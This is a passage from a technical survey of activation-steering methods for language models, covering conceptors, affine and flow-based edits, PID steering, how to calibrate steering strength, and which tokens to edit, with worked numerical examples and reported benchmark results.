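Adding a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount, which works poorly when different activations need different shifts. Suppose two coordinates encode language, with English text around (0, 0), French around (4, 0) and Italian around (0, 3). To reach Italian, an English activation needs the shift (0, 3) and a French one needs (−4, 3). The average of these shifts, (−2, 3), takes English to (−2, 3) and French to (2, 3), so both land 2 units from the Italian point. An edit to the two-dimensional subspace that replaces both coordinates with (0, 3) would work from either starting point.

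Something like this may explain why Braun and colleagues found fixed vectors unreliable for behaviours without a coherent direction. More flexible operations can handle these behaviours, but they have more parameters to fit.

### Using a subspace to clean the vector

Sometimes the trouble lies in the vector and not in the addition. If most examples of a concept happen to be about cooking, the difference in means will contain a cooking direction too. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, filter out such components by comparing the target concept with many others. For each concept they compute a scatter matrix S, the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ, where μ is the mean of all the concept means. They then form

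A = S(target) − r · average S(other concepts)

and keep the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. The steering vector is the target's mean minus μ, projected onto these directions.

Suppose the target's scatter is 9 along a concept direction and 6 along a topic direction, while the other concepts' scatter averages 1 and 8 along the same directions. With r = 1, subtracting the others' scatter from the target's gives 8 and −2. Keeping only the concept direction changes a mean difference of (3, 2) to (3, 0).

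A test of the filter used ten AxBench concepts, with about 90% of the examples drawn from one cluster of topics. Without the projection, the overall score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.85. With the projection, the score was 0.543 and the cosine was 0.07. In the main AxBench comparison on Gemma-2-9B, the method scored 0.84, against 0.48 for contrastive activation addition and 1.03 for prompting. Using the same k and r for every concept lowered the method's score from 0.84 to 0.70. Since the method still adds one vector at one layer, much of the apparent limit of addition may be due to contamination of v.

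### Conceptors

A conceptor replaces addition with multiplication by a matrix. The idea comes from work on recurrent networks, and Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, applied it to language models. They stack n activations that show the behaviour as the rows of a matrix X, compute R = XᵀX/n, and set

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

The steered activation is βCh, where β is the strength. The parameter α, called the aperture, controls how much of the activation survives. If s is the average squared size of the training activations along one of R's eigenvectors, C multiplies the component along that eigenvector by

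s / (s + α⁻²).

Postmus and Abreu found that an aperture α of 0.1 was at or near the best value in all their experiments. α⁻² is then 100, so C keeps 90% of a component with s = 900, half of one with s = 100 and about 1% of one with s = 1. As the aperture grows, C approaches the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged.

They steered GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to perform simple functions such as turning a word into its opposite. Each accuracy below is the best over all layers and settings. Centring means subtracting a background average from the steering vector before adding the vector to the model's activations.

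| Task | Adding the mean | Adding the centred mean | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% |

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied conceptors to sentiment, political leaning and depressive language in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*. They computed each conceptor from 100 sentence pairs, pooling both poles, such as positive and negative sentiment. On 500 new prompts in Gemma-2-9B-IT, the steered answer scored higher than the unsteered one 72% of the time for sentiment (61% with the best additive baseline), 60% for political leaning (51%) and 57% for depression (55%). A rate of 50% would mean no effect.

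For sentiment in the Gemma models, the main directions of the pooled activations contain at least 95% of the difference-in-means vector. The researchers conclude that a conceptor can achieve any effect that addition can, but this doesn't follow, because a conceptor only shrinks components along its eigenvectors and never reverses them. It can make an existing leaning more prominent, but it doesn't inherently favour either pole. Their political test is consistent with this, since the conceptor raised the probability of left-leaning answers from 0.64 to 0.80 in a model that already favoured them. Their difference-in-means baseline subtracted activations on random sentences instead of those of the opposite pole, so they didn't compare conceptors with the usual contrastive vector.

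Stability depends on how one applies the matrix. A configuration counted as degenerate if its outputs averaged more than twice the normal length. This happened in 58% of configurations when adding the mean activation, 30% with the difference vector, and 13% with the blend (1 − β)h + βCh. Replacing the activation with βCh usually steered more strongly, but 38% of configurations were degenerate. Two hundred sentences span at most 200 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, and C removes everything outside that span, so replacement can discard much of the activation.

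### Affine maps

An affine map rescales an activation as well as shifting it, so it can match the spread of the target activations and not only their mean. Linear-AcT, short for linear activation transport, takes its map from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. In one dimension the cheapest plan is to pair the smallest source value with the smallest target value, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. *Beyond Steering Vector* describes how the method does this for each coordinate separately, fits a straight line to the pairs, and applies

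h ← h + λ(w ⊙ h + b − h),

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and λ is the strength.

Suppose one coordinate takes the values −2, 0 and 2 without the concept and 4, 5 and 6 with it. The fitted line is 0.5h + 5, which reproduces the target values exactly at λ = 1. Adding the difference in means, 5, would give 3, 5 and 7, which have the same mean as the target values but twice the spread.

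Matching the spread has brought little benefit so far. On TruthfulQA, *ODESteer* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports Linear-AcT within 0.7 points of contrastive activation addition in all four models tested. On AxBench, *Beyond Steering Vector* reports 0.270 for Linear-AcT at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.322 for plain difference in means. Xenos and colleagues got a clear improvement over contrastive activation addition in Qwen3-8B (0.58 against 0.41) but none in Gemma-2-9B. One possible reason for the limited benefit is that the map treats each coordinate separately, so it can't capture how coordinates vary together.

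LoReFT instead learns which combinations of coordinates to edit. Its formula is

h ← h + Pᵀ(Wh + b − Ph).

The rows of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span a small subspace, so Ph gives the activation's coordinates there. The edit replaces these coordinates with Wh + b and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If W = 0, the new coordinates are always b, which is what the language example needs. If P also has only one row, LoReFT sets the coordinate along one direction to a fixed value. If W is nonzero, the new coordinates can depend on the whole activation, so they can differ between two French sentences.

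Gradient descent fits P, W and b to example answers, using the same language-modelling loss that SSV uses to fit its fixed vectors. On English prompts in Gemma-2-2B, Yang and colleagues found that LoReFT raised concept expression by 1.21 and lowered fluency by 0.04, while SSV raised concept expression by 0.71 and lowered fluency by 0.35. Instruction relevance fell by 0.42 with LoReFT and by 0.54 with SSV. Since both methods use the same loss, the form of the edit is a likely reason for the gap.

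### A detour through a larger space

Two groups of activations can have the same mean and still differ. If one group consists of −3 and 3 and the other of −1 and 1, the difference in means is zero, so it gives no direction at all. HiDRA, which Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, propose, looks for such differences in a larger space. It multiplies the activation by a random matrix M with more rows than columns, applies a nonlinear function σ, adds a difference-in-means vector d computed in that space, and maps the result back:

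h ← M⁺σ⁻¹(σ(Mh) + αd),

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M. The function σ is LeakyReLU, which keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a constant between 0 and 1.

If the constant is 0.5 and the larger space has two coordinates, σ(h) and σ(−h), both coordinates average 0.75 in the wide group and 0.25 in the narrow one. The difference in means, d = (0.5, 0.5), now separates groups that originally had the same mean. Pham and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

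Their proof concerns how well the larger space separates the groups, and doesn't guarantee that the map back moves activations in the right direction. In the example, an activation of 1 becomes (1, −0.5). Adding d gives (1.5, 0), and mapping back gives 0.75, so the activation has moved inwards although the target group lies further out. With a real behaviour, the groups usually differ in their means as well, and Pham and colleagues report better steering than their baselines on several tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, however, Yang and colleagues measured a gain in overall score of less than 0.1 for HiDRA.

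### Following a path in small steps

All these operations change the activation once. Zhao and colleagues treat addition as one large step along a path that a method could follow in many small steps. At every point h, a vector field v(h) gives the direction of travel, and the path obeys the ordinary differential equation (ODE)

dh/dt = v(h), for t from 0 to T.

The end time T acts as the strength. Euler's method, the simplest way to follow such a path numerically, divides T into N steps and repeats

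h ← h + (T/N) v(h).

With N = 1, this is ordinary addition. Extra steps change the result only if v depends on the current activation, because otherwise the small steps add up to the one large step.

ODESteer's vector field v(h) is the gradient of a barrier function B(h), scaled to length one. Barrier functions come from control theory and are positive in a desirable region and negative outside it. Here B(h) estimates log(p₊(h)/p₋(h)), where p₊ and p₋ are the densities of positive and negative examples at h. If both groups were Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction, the gradient of B would equal the difference in means. ODESteer doesn't assume this, and fits B using logistic regression on random polynomial features of the activation, which include products of coordinates.

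For example, let B(h) = h₁h₂, so that activations are desirable when their two coordinates have the same sign. The gradient is (h₂, h₁). At (4, −3) it is (−3, 4), which normalizes to v = (−0.6, 0.8). An Euler step of length 1 leads to (3.4, −2.2), where the direction becomes (−0.54, 0.84). After five such steps the activation is near (2.5, 1.5), and B has risen from −12 to 3.7. One step of length 5 in the original direction ends at (1, 1), where B is 1.

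Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of a varying direction separately from the effect of extra steps. They used inference-time intervention as the fixed-direction version because it also uses logistic regression, but only on the raw activation. Each score is truthfulness multiplied by informativeness on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Inference-time intervention | ODESteer, one step | ODESteer, several steps |
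|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 34.7 | 40.8 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.4 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4 | 62.1 | 63.2 |

Letting the direction depend on the activation raised scores by 6 to 12 points, and the extra steps raised them by another 1 to 2. On a helpfulness test, the extra steps raised the win rate by 1.6 to 2.3 points, about as much as results varied between runs.

Yang and colleagues also tested both versions of ODESteer. On Gemma-2-2B, neither raised the overall score by as much as 0.1, while difference in means raised it by more than that. Both versions had such small effects that comparing them doesn't support using the extra steps. Yang and colleagues steered mostly towards narrow topics, whereas Zhao and colleagues steered towards broad qualities such as truthfulness.

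### FLAS: a path that depends on a description

FLAS (flow-based activation steering), the method in *Beyond Steering Vector*, learns one vector field for all concepts. A small network computes the velocity v(h, t, c) from the current activation h, the time t and a text description c of the concept. The update at step k is

h ← h + (T/N) v(h, kT/N, c).

The standard setting is T = 2 and N = 3, so each step adds two thirds of the velocity. If the activation is (3, 4) and the network returns a velocity of (3, −1.5), the first step moves the activation to (5, 3), where the network computes a new velocity. *UniSteer* (2026) also uses text to guide a flow through activation space.

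The network is a single transformer-style block in which each token's activation attends to the encoded description and then to the activations of earlier tokens, so the shift can differ from token to token. Training uses example answers for about 16,000 concepts and the ordinary language-modelling loss, with T drawn at random between 0.5 and 2. An extra loss term penalises velocities that point the same way for different concepts. Removing this term lowered the score on unseen concepts from 1.015 to 0.932.

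On unseen concepts, FLAS scores 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.113 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. FLAS used the same T for every concept, while many earlier methods tuned their strength for each one. The lead on the smaller model is large, but the 0.022 lead on the 9B model could be due to the choice of concepts. The prompting score comes from earlier work with a different sample of concepts, and on the smaller model, the choice of 100 test concepts could by itself shift the FLAS score by almost 0.04.

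The learned paths are curved. In a ten-step version, the early steps had a cosine similarity below 0.25 with the late steps, while the late steps had a similarity above 0.7 with one another. Paths for different concepts started in a shared direction and then curved towards separate regions. The total shift also varied between tokens. The average cosine similarity between shifts at different positions was 0.29, compared with 1 for a fixed vector.

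*Beyond Steering Vector* infers that effective steering requires curved, multi-step changes that vary by token. The evidence for a curve is weaker than it looks, because later layers receive only the activation at the end of the path, and a straight path to the same endpoint would have exactly the same effect. The curve shows only how this network reaches its endpoint. Repeating the computation raised the score from 0.837 with one step to 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three, and more steps brought no reliable gain. But a deeper network might find equally good endpoints in one step, and the paper doesn't test one. The variation between tokens is better evidence against fixed vectors, because the endpoints differ from token to token.

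### Data and computing costs

Flexible methods have many more numbers to fit, as a count for Gemma-2-2B at one layer shows.

| Method | Fitted numbers | How the method obtains them |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 2,304 | Averaging |
| Linear-AcT | 4,608 | Pairing values and fitting lines |
| LoReFT with a four-dimensional subspace | About 18,400 | Gradient descent |
| Conceptor | About 5.3 million | One matrix inversion |
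| FLAS | 97.6 million, shared by all concepts | Gradient descent |

Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024), in *Steering Clear*, studied the trade-off in a toy classification task. They made steering harder by packing more features into the same number of dimensions, steering more attributes at once, and giving the steered attribute more possible values. Fixed vectors did worse as difficulty rose, whereas edits that involved projections did worse only when data were scarce. With few examples, fixed vectors usually performed better, even on hard tasks. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* reports a similar pattern for a shift that depends linearly on the activation. On easy tasks, this shift needed more data than a fixed vector. Neither study used a language model, and the features in *Steering Clear* were all categorical and not in superposition.

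Results from language models partly agree. When Yang and colleagues cut the number of examples on Gemma-2-9B, FLAS lost a larger share of its gain than difference in means did, but it also lost a larger share than HyperSteer, which has far more parameters. The number of parameters alone therefore doesn't determine how much data a method needs.

The most flexible method isn't always the best either. For concepts seen in training on Gemma-2-2B, *Beyond Steering Vector* reports scores of 1.025 for FLAS and 0.722 for LoReFT. In SteerScope's English test on the same model, FLAS raised concept expression less than LoReFT (1.06 against 1.21) and lowered relevance more (0.67 against 0.42). It also lost over half its overall gain in other languages. The amount of training data could explain the reversal, since Yang and colleagues trained on 500 concepts, and FLAS began to outperform prompting on unseen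 concepts only at some point between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts. Someone who wants to steer towards a few known concepts may therefore do better with a separate LoReFT edit for each.

FLAS also runs its network three times for every generated token. This made generation 52% slower on the 2B model and 39% slower on the 9B model, while adding a fixed vector took almost no extra time. A conceptor adds one matrix multiplication per token and, for a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, uses 67 megabytes of memory per layer.

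## How strongly to steer

As α grows, a steered model's answers show no visible change at first, then show the target behaviour while still making sense, and finally become incoherent. If the target is emojis, an answer about machine learning has none at low α, a few in sensible places at moderate α, and turns into a row of emojis at high α.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, mapped these stages with 1.4 million steered answers from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The experiment covered 150 concepts, 50 prompts and up to 45 strengths, and a judge model labelled each answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered. As α rose, under-steering steadily gave way to over-steering, while the success rate rose and then fell. Across all strengths, 16 to 22% of attempts with difference-in-means vectors succeeded. Steering towards surface features such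 as emojis or capital letters succeeded less than half as often as steering towards tones and personas. For some concepts, answers went from under-steered to over-steered within a small range of α, while other concepts had a wide range of useful strengths. The prompt also affected the results, but less than the concept did.

### Comparing α across papers

The number α means little on its own, because the length of the edit is |α| times the length of v, and the effect depends on how that compares with the length of the activation. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines a relative strength

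η = |α|·‖v‖ / r,

where r is the average norm of the unsteered activations at the edited layer. Suppose r is 300 and the raw difference in means has length 45. These values fall within the ranges that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) gives for three layers of a vision-language model. An edit with α = 2 then has length 90 and a relative strength of 0.3. The same edit has a different α under each common convention:

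| Scaling of v | Length of v | α for the same edit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference in means | 45 | 2 |
| Rescaled to length one | 1 | 90 |
| Rescaled to the typical norm of h | 300 | 0.3 |

*Steering Awareness* (2025) uses raw vectors, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses unit vectors. Xenos and colleagues multiply a unit vector by the norm of each activation, so their α is already a relative strength. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) rescales v to the norm of the layer's mean activation.

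Rescaling v to length one doesn't make α comparable between models, because their activations differ in size. In *Steering grids*, the average activation norm at the edited layer was 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. With α = 10, the edit's length is 0.6%, 1.3% and 29% of these norms. Vu and Nguyen found that norms also grow exponentially with depth, so α isn't comparable between layers either.

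Even r depends on which tokens one measures. The Qwen figure is an average over prompt tokens, including the chat template, but the norm at generated tokens was about 840. An edit of length 1,000 is therefore 63% of the norm by the first measure and 119% by the second. Among tokens of the same kind, a single average usually summarizes the norms well. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured norms at the last token in eight models and found that, after the first three layers, the norms typically varied by less than 15% of their mean. The much wider spread that Aparin and Gaintseva found in Gemma-2-9B-it is an exception.

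In *FearCaut-Qwen*, a relative strength of 1 would be about seven times the length of the raw difference between emotional and neutral text, so the paper scales its edits by that length.

Raw units can also produce misleading trends. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with raw vectors and one fixed coefficient, and the effect seemed to grow steadily with model size. But the ratio of ‖v‖ to the activation norm ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 with no clear relation to size. When they used relative strength and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, they found no significant trend but couldn't rule out a moderate increase. Units weren't the only problem, because the trend also disappeared when they kept the raw units and used a stricter measure of the effect.

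### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the effect of α in a simplified language model. They assume that:

- the vocabulary splits into separate sets of tokens, one per concept
- each context contains tokens from a single concept, and a token is more likely after a context from its own concept
- the model stores a freely chosen vector h for each context and turns it into token scores with one matrix, so no further layers follow the edit
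- training has reproduced the probabilities in the data exactly.

The steering vector is the difference in means between contexts with and without the target concept. Each token z has a log-odds score M(z), its average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. Because the scores are linear in h, adding αv multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)), and softmax then rescales the results to sum to one:

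p(z; α) ∝ p(z)·exp(αM(z)).

Take three possible next tokens, of which "joyful" and "happy" belong to the target concept:

| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 2 | 1% | 26% | 84% | 98% |
| happy | 1 | 9% | 32% | 14% | 2% |
| table | 0 | 90% | 43% | 3% | under 1% |

As steering gets stronger, the probability of "happy" rises and then falls, even though steering favours the word throughout. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the model's current predictions. Stronger steering raises that average, which passes 1, the M of "happy", at α = 2.25. Above that strength, "happy" loses more probability to "joyful" than it gains from "table". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of every token rises and then falls in this way, except for tokens with the highest or lowest M. Tokens outside the target concept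 peak at lower strengths than those inside it, so at some strengths the target concept is likely but the model still has several words to choose from.

The probability of the target concept as a whole keeps rising as steering gets stronger. In the example, it goes from 10% to 57%, 97% and nearly 100%, and in general it follows an S-shaped curve.

The theory also predicts the cost. Cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, rises for small α by about

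½Vα²,

where V is the variance of M over the model's next-token predictions, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small α therefore quadruples the damage. The formula has no term proportional to α, so very weak steering costs almost nothing, but any steering that changes the predictions makes a perfectly trained model worse at predicting ordinary text. That doesn't mean every steered answer is worse, because ordinary text isn't what someone who steers a model is asking for.

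In a real transformer, normalisation limits the effect of increasing α. As α grows, αv becomes much larger than everything else in the residual stream, so the scores approach those the model would compute from v alone. The prompt loses its influence, and the cross-entropy levels off.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. They built vectors for 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics, each from 500 positive and 500 negative texts. To measure how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and had Gemma 3 12B check the completions for any related word. They also measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text.

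As predicted, cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero and plateaued at large α in all the models. Most of the plotted tokens showed the bump, but these were only the eight most likely tokens at α = 200, a small part of the vocabulary. When a middle layer was steered, the tokens that took over at high strength were generally not those with the most extreme M. They were when the final layer was steered, which is expected because the theory includes no layers after the edit.

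The S-shape for concept probability was the weakest match. It appeared in most cases but was less clear for early layers and for harder concepts such as lying. Sometimes punctuation became the most likely token and the output degenerated. In one case, the curve for evil rose, dipped and rose again because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A more precise judging prompt removed much of the false early rise.

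### Preference and utility

A judge's score for steered text mixes two effects of strength, since gibberish can hide a strong leaning towards the target. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate them using matched answers to the same prompt, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

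utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)).

Suppose steering lowers the probability of the positive review from 0.03 to 0.009 and that of the negative review from 0.01 to 0.001. Preference rises, because the odds in favour of the positive review go from 3:1 to 9:1, but utility falls, because the combined probability of the two reviews drops from 4% to 1%. Utility is a strict measure because it falls just as much when probability shifts to other good reviews as when it shifts to nonsense.

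Xu and colleagues varied the steering strength α in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Preference rose roughly linearly at small strengths, then curved and flattened. Utility was highest near α = 0, fell as α moved away from zero in either direction, and then levelled off. The same pattern appeared when they scaled fine-tuned weight changes up and down, so it isn't specific to steering vectors.

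They explain the pattern by supposing that normal activations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, and that later layers handle activations less reliably the further they are from it. A factor D(α) between 0 and 1 represents this reliability:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)⁻ᵖ

preference = (aα + b)·D(α) + c

utility = b′·D(α) + c′.

Here α₀ is the strength at which the path comes closest to the manifold, and L and p control how quickly reliability falls from there. Near α₀, D is close to 1 and preference is linear in α. Further out, the decay has the larger effect on preference.

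The curves fit well, with R² above 0.95 in most cases, but this is weak evidence for a manifold. D has separate constants for positive and negative strengths, so the preference formula has nine adjustable constants, and a formula that flexible could fit many smooth curves. The model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues contains no manifold, yet it also gets worse at predicting text as α grows, entirely because probability shifts between tokens.

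The analysis also led to a training loss, SPLIT, which keeps both matched answers likely while pushing their log-probabilities apart by a set margin. For steering vectors on ten AxBench concepts, SPLIT had a higher overall score than RePS in the Gemma model (1.65 versus 1.56), but only slightly higher in the Qwen model (1.65 versus 1.64).

### Why the safe strength differs between inputs

For a single input, the ideal edit changes the current activation to one that produces a fluent answer with the concept. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* calls the direction of this edit the input's axis. A vector averaged over many examples also has a part perpendicular to that axis. This part helps steering if it contains more of the target concept than of all other concepts combined, and hinders it otherwise.

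One can't tell in advance which case applies, because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Suppose three concepts in a two-dimensional space have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A difference of (3, 4) between two activations could be 3 units of the first concept and 4 of the second, or 5 units of the third. An extra push along the first concept could help under one of these readings and interfere under the other, even though the activations are the same.

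To test the role of the perpendicular part, the researchers gradually shrank it in Gemma-2B-IT. With less of it, the concept needed a higher strength to appear, but the output also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. Among pairs of inputs for the same concept, those with more similar axes were no more alike in the strength at which the concept first appeared (correlation −0.03). This fits the hypothesis, but any other source of unpredictable variation between inputs would give the same result.

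Computing the axis requires an activation that already expresses the concept, so the hypothesis is more useful for explaining failures than for preventing them. It also suggests that one fixed α will be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others, which is an argument for methods that set the strength based on the input.

### Searching under a quality limit

Researchers usually choose α by grid search. Testing 45 strengths on 50 prompts requires generating 2,250 full answers for one concept at one layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, for example because a few tokens take nearly all the probability. One then picks the strength below that point that produces the most concept expression while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a chosen limit.

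Raj ran this kind of search with contrastive activation addition, for seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj first chose the layer by its effect on the behaviour, then tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. A strength was acceptable if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy was no more than a set limit below zero on each of three tests of knowledge and reasoning. The limit was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj took the acceptable strength with the largest effect and then checked it on new questions.

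The effects on behaviour carried over well between the two sets of questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945, but the limits on damage did so less well. With a 1-point limit, only 37.5% of the nonzero choices passed both the behaviour and accuracy checks again, compared with 72.7% with a 3-point limit and 76.8% with a 5-point limit.

Sampling noise probably explains much of the failure with a budget of 1 point. Each test had about 1,500 questions. If steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of them, the confidence interval extends about 1.1 points either side of the estimate. A harmless strength would then usually fail, and many of the strengths that passed would do so by chance. A budget of 3 points is more realistic for tests of this size. Some of the chosen settings passed all three tests but still harmed abilities that the search hadn't protected.

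### Predicting success from the first few tokens

Much of the cost of a grid search goes on finishing answers that were bound to fail. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier, SteerBoost, to predict the outcome from the first six tokens. They generate these tokens with steering and then run the unsteered model on exactly the same text, so any difference between the two sets of activations comes from the edit. At several tokens and layers, they measure:

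- how closely the steered activation points along v
- how far it has moved from the unsteered one, and how much of its original direction it keeps
- how closely the movement itself points along v.

The classifier also receives the changes in these measurements from token to token, along with the steering strength and the length of v. It consists of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.

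Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on 120 concepts and held out 30. They scored it by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for under-steering, success and over-steering, giving rare outcomes equal weight. For difference-in-means vectors, it scored about 0.8 on new prompts with the training concepts and about 0.7 on the held-out concepts. It recognised over-steering most reliably, identifying 87 to 93% of cases, but mistook 20 to 37% of successes for under-steering. A simpler classifier that used a single activation did about as well on the training concepts if the researchers picked the best token and layer, but lost 9 to 13 points on the held-out ones.

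SteerBoost ranks the candidate strengths by their predicted chance of success, and the model then writes full answers in that order until the judge accepts one. With at most 20 attempts per prompt, this method found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every candidate, and generated 11% as many tokens. A fairer comparison is with the simpler strategy of raising α until an answer succeeds, and SteerBoost needed about 40% as many tokens as that strategy. SteerBoost still relies on a judge for every prompt, and its training data came from the kind of exhaustive search it is meant to replace.

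### Feedback across layers: PID Steering

When a method edits every layer, it can set each edit according to what the earlier ones achieved. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, borrow the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller from engineering, where it keeps a quantity such as temperature at a chosen value. Layers take the place of time steps. The error r(k) is the difference in means at layer k, after the edits to earlier layers. The vector to add is

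u(k) = K_p·r(k) + K_i·(r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d·(r(k) − r(k−1)).

The proportional term corrects the current error, as ordinary difference-in-means steering does. If each layer pushes the activations back a little, this term alone leaves a steady error. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing until the error is gone, but it can overshoot. The derivative term responds to the latest change in the error and weakens the edit when the error is shrinking.

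Suppose the errors along one direction are 4, 2 and 1.5 at three successive layers, and the constants K_p, K_i and K_d are 1, 0.1 and 0.2. At the third layer, the proportional, integral and derivative terms are 1.5, 0.6 and −0.1, so the edit is 2.0. The paper proves that, if the system is stable, the integral term cancels the part of a steady disturbance that steering can reach, and that the derivative term never increases the first overshoot.

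One experiment used the method to make text less toxic. The models continued 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic language, and a classifier measured the share of toxic continuations.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, toxic | Gemma-2-2B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, toxic | Llama-3-8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.17% | 53.1 | 5.80% | 65.3 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.20% | 51.7 | 1.82% | 64.3 |
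| Proportional term only | 0.68% | 51.8 | 1.21% | 64.2 |
| PID Steering | 0.51% | 51.3 | 0.72% | 64.5 |

PID Steering's lead over the proportional term alone is about as large as the variation between runs. Recomputing the error after each edit helped more. Without this step, the proportional version left 1.12% and 1.78% of continuations toxic. PID Steering raised the Gemma model's perplexity on Wikipedia from 14.0 to 15.2, slightly more than the proportional version did (14.9), so part of its advantage on that model may come from steering harder.

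PID Steering replaces the strength α with three constants, which the user still has to choose. In the Gemma model, most of the benefit came from raising K_i from 0 to 0.05, and toxicity changed little after that, so the constants may not need very precise tuning. The feedback also uses only averages over training examples. The method computes its vectors in advance and adds the same ones to every prompt, including those that need a weaker edit.

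## Which tokens to steer, and for how long

Contrastive activation addition steers every token after the user's prompt. Other methods edit only the prompt, only its last token, or a changing selection of tokens in the answer. With a 20-token prompt and a 100-token answer, these options differ widely in the number of edits they make at a layer:

| Tokens steered | Edits | When editing stops |
|---|---|---|
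| Last prompt token | 1 | Before the answer begins |
| All prompt tokens | 20 | Before the answer begins |
| Opening span of five tokens | 5 | Early in the answer |
| Half of the answer's tokens | About 50 | Near the end of the answer |
| Every generated token | About 100 | At the end of the answer |
| All tokens | About 120 | At the end of the answer |

Recent papers still differ in which tokens they steer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds its vector at every token position, while *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) edits only the last prompt token. The sycophancy paper selects its edit using the scores of the possible answers as the next token. The model computes those scores at the last prompt token, so editing only that token is a natural choice. The usable strength also depends on the position. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*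 tested strengths up to 50 at the last prompt token of a Gemma model but only up to 3 at all tokens.

### How edits accumulate and persist

Suppose a method adds αv after layer 16 to every generated token. The edits accumulate in the keys and values of later layers, but not at layer 16 itself, because the model computes each new token's activation there from lower layers, which the method doesn't change. If a head in a later layer spread its attention evenly over a 20-token prompt and the answer so far, half of that attention would go to edited positions after 20 generated tokens, and 80% after 80.

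A single edit to the last prompt token alters only one position in the cache. If attention were spread evenly over a 20-token prompt and the text generated after it, that position's share of attention would fall from about 5% at the start to 1% after 80 generated tokens. Real attention heads are more selective and may keep attending to that position. The edit can also affect later tokens through the text already generated, as when it makes the model open with "Sorry" and a refusal follows.

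However, the generated text doesn't always carry the effect forward after steering stops. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steered Mistral 7B towards Italian at the first generation step only and asked it to name two types of desert biome. The model began with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English, producing "Due to the arid climate". Steering only the first step almost never switched the language. It also did poorly for unsafe and informal text, and looked successful only for safe and formal text, which the model tends to write anyway.

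### Prefix Steering

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu) tests how well steering a short opening span can replace steering the whole answer. The method, Prefix Steering, starts at the last prompt token and stops after k tokens. With k = 1 it edits only the last prompt token, and with k = 5 it also edits the first four tokens of the answer. It uses ordinary difference-in-means vectors, applied by either addition or COAST.

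The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Three of the five tasks each called for a general quality: safe responses to harmful requests, positive sentiment or politeness. In the other two, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and then state its answer in a set format, either boxed or plain text. Zhu and Zhu measured side effects by accuracy, using the mathematics problems for the format tasks and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the other three. They chose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy.

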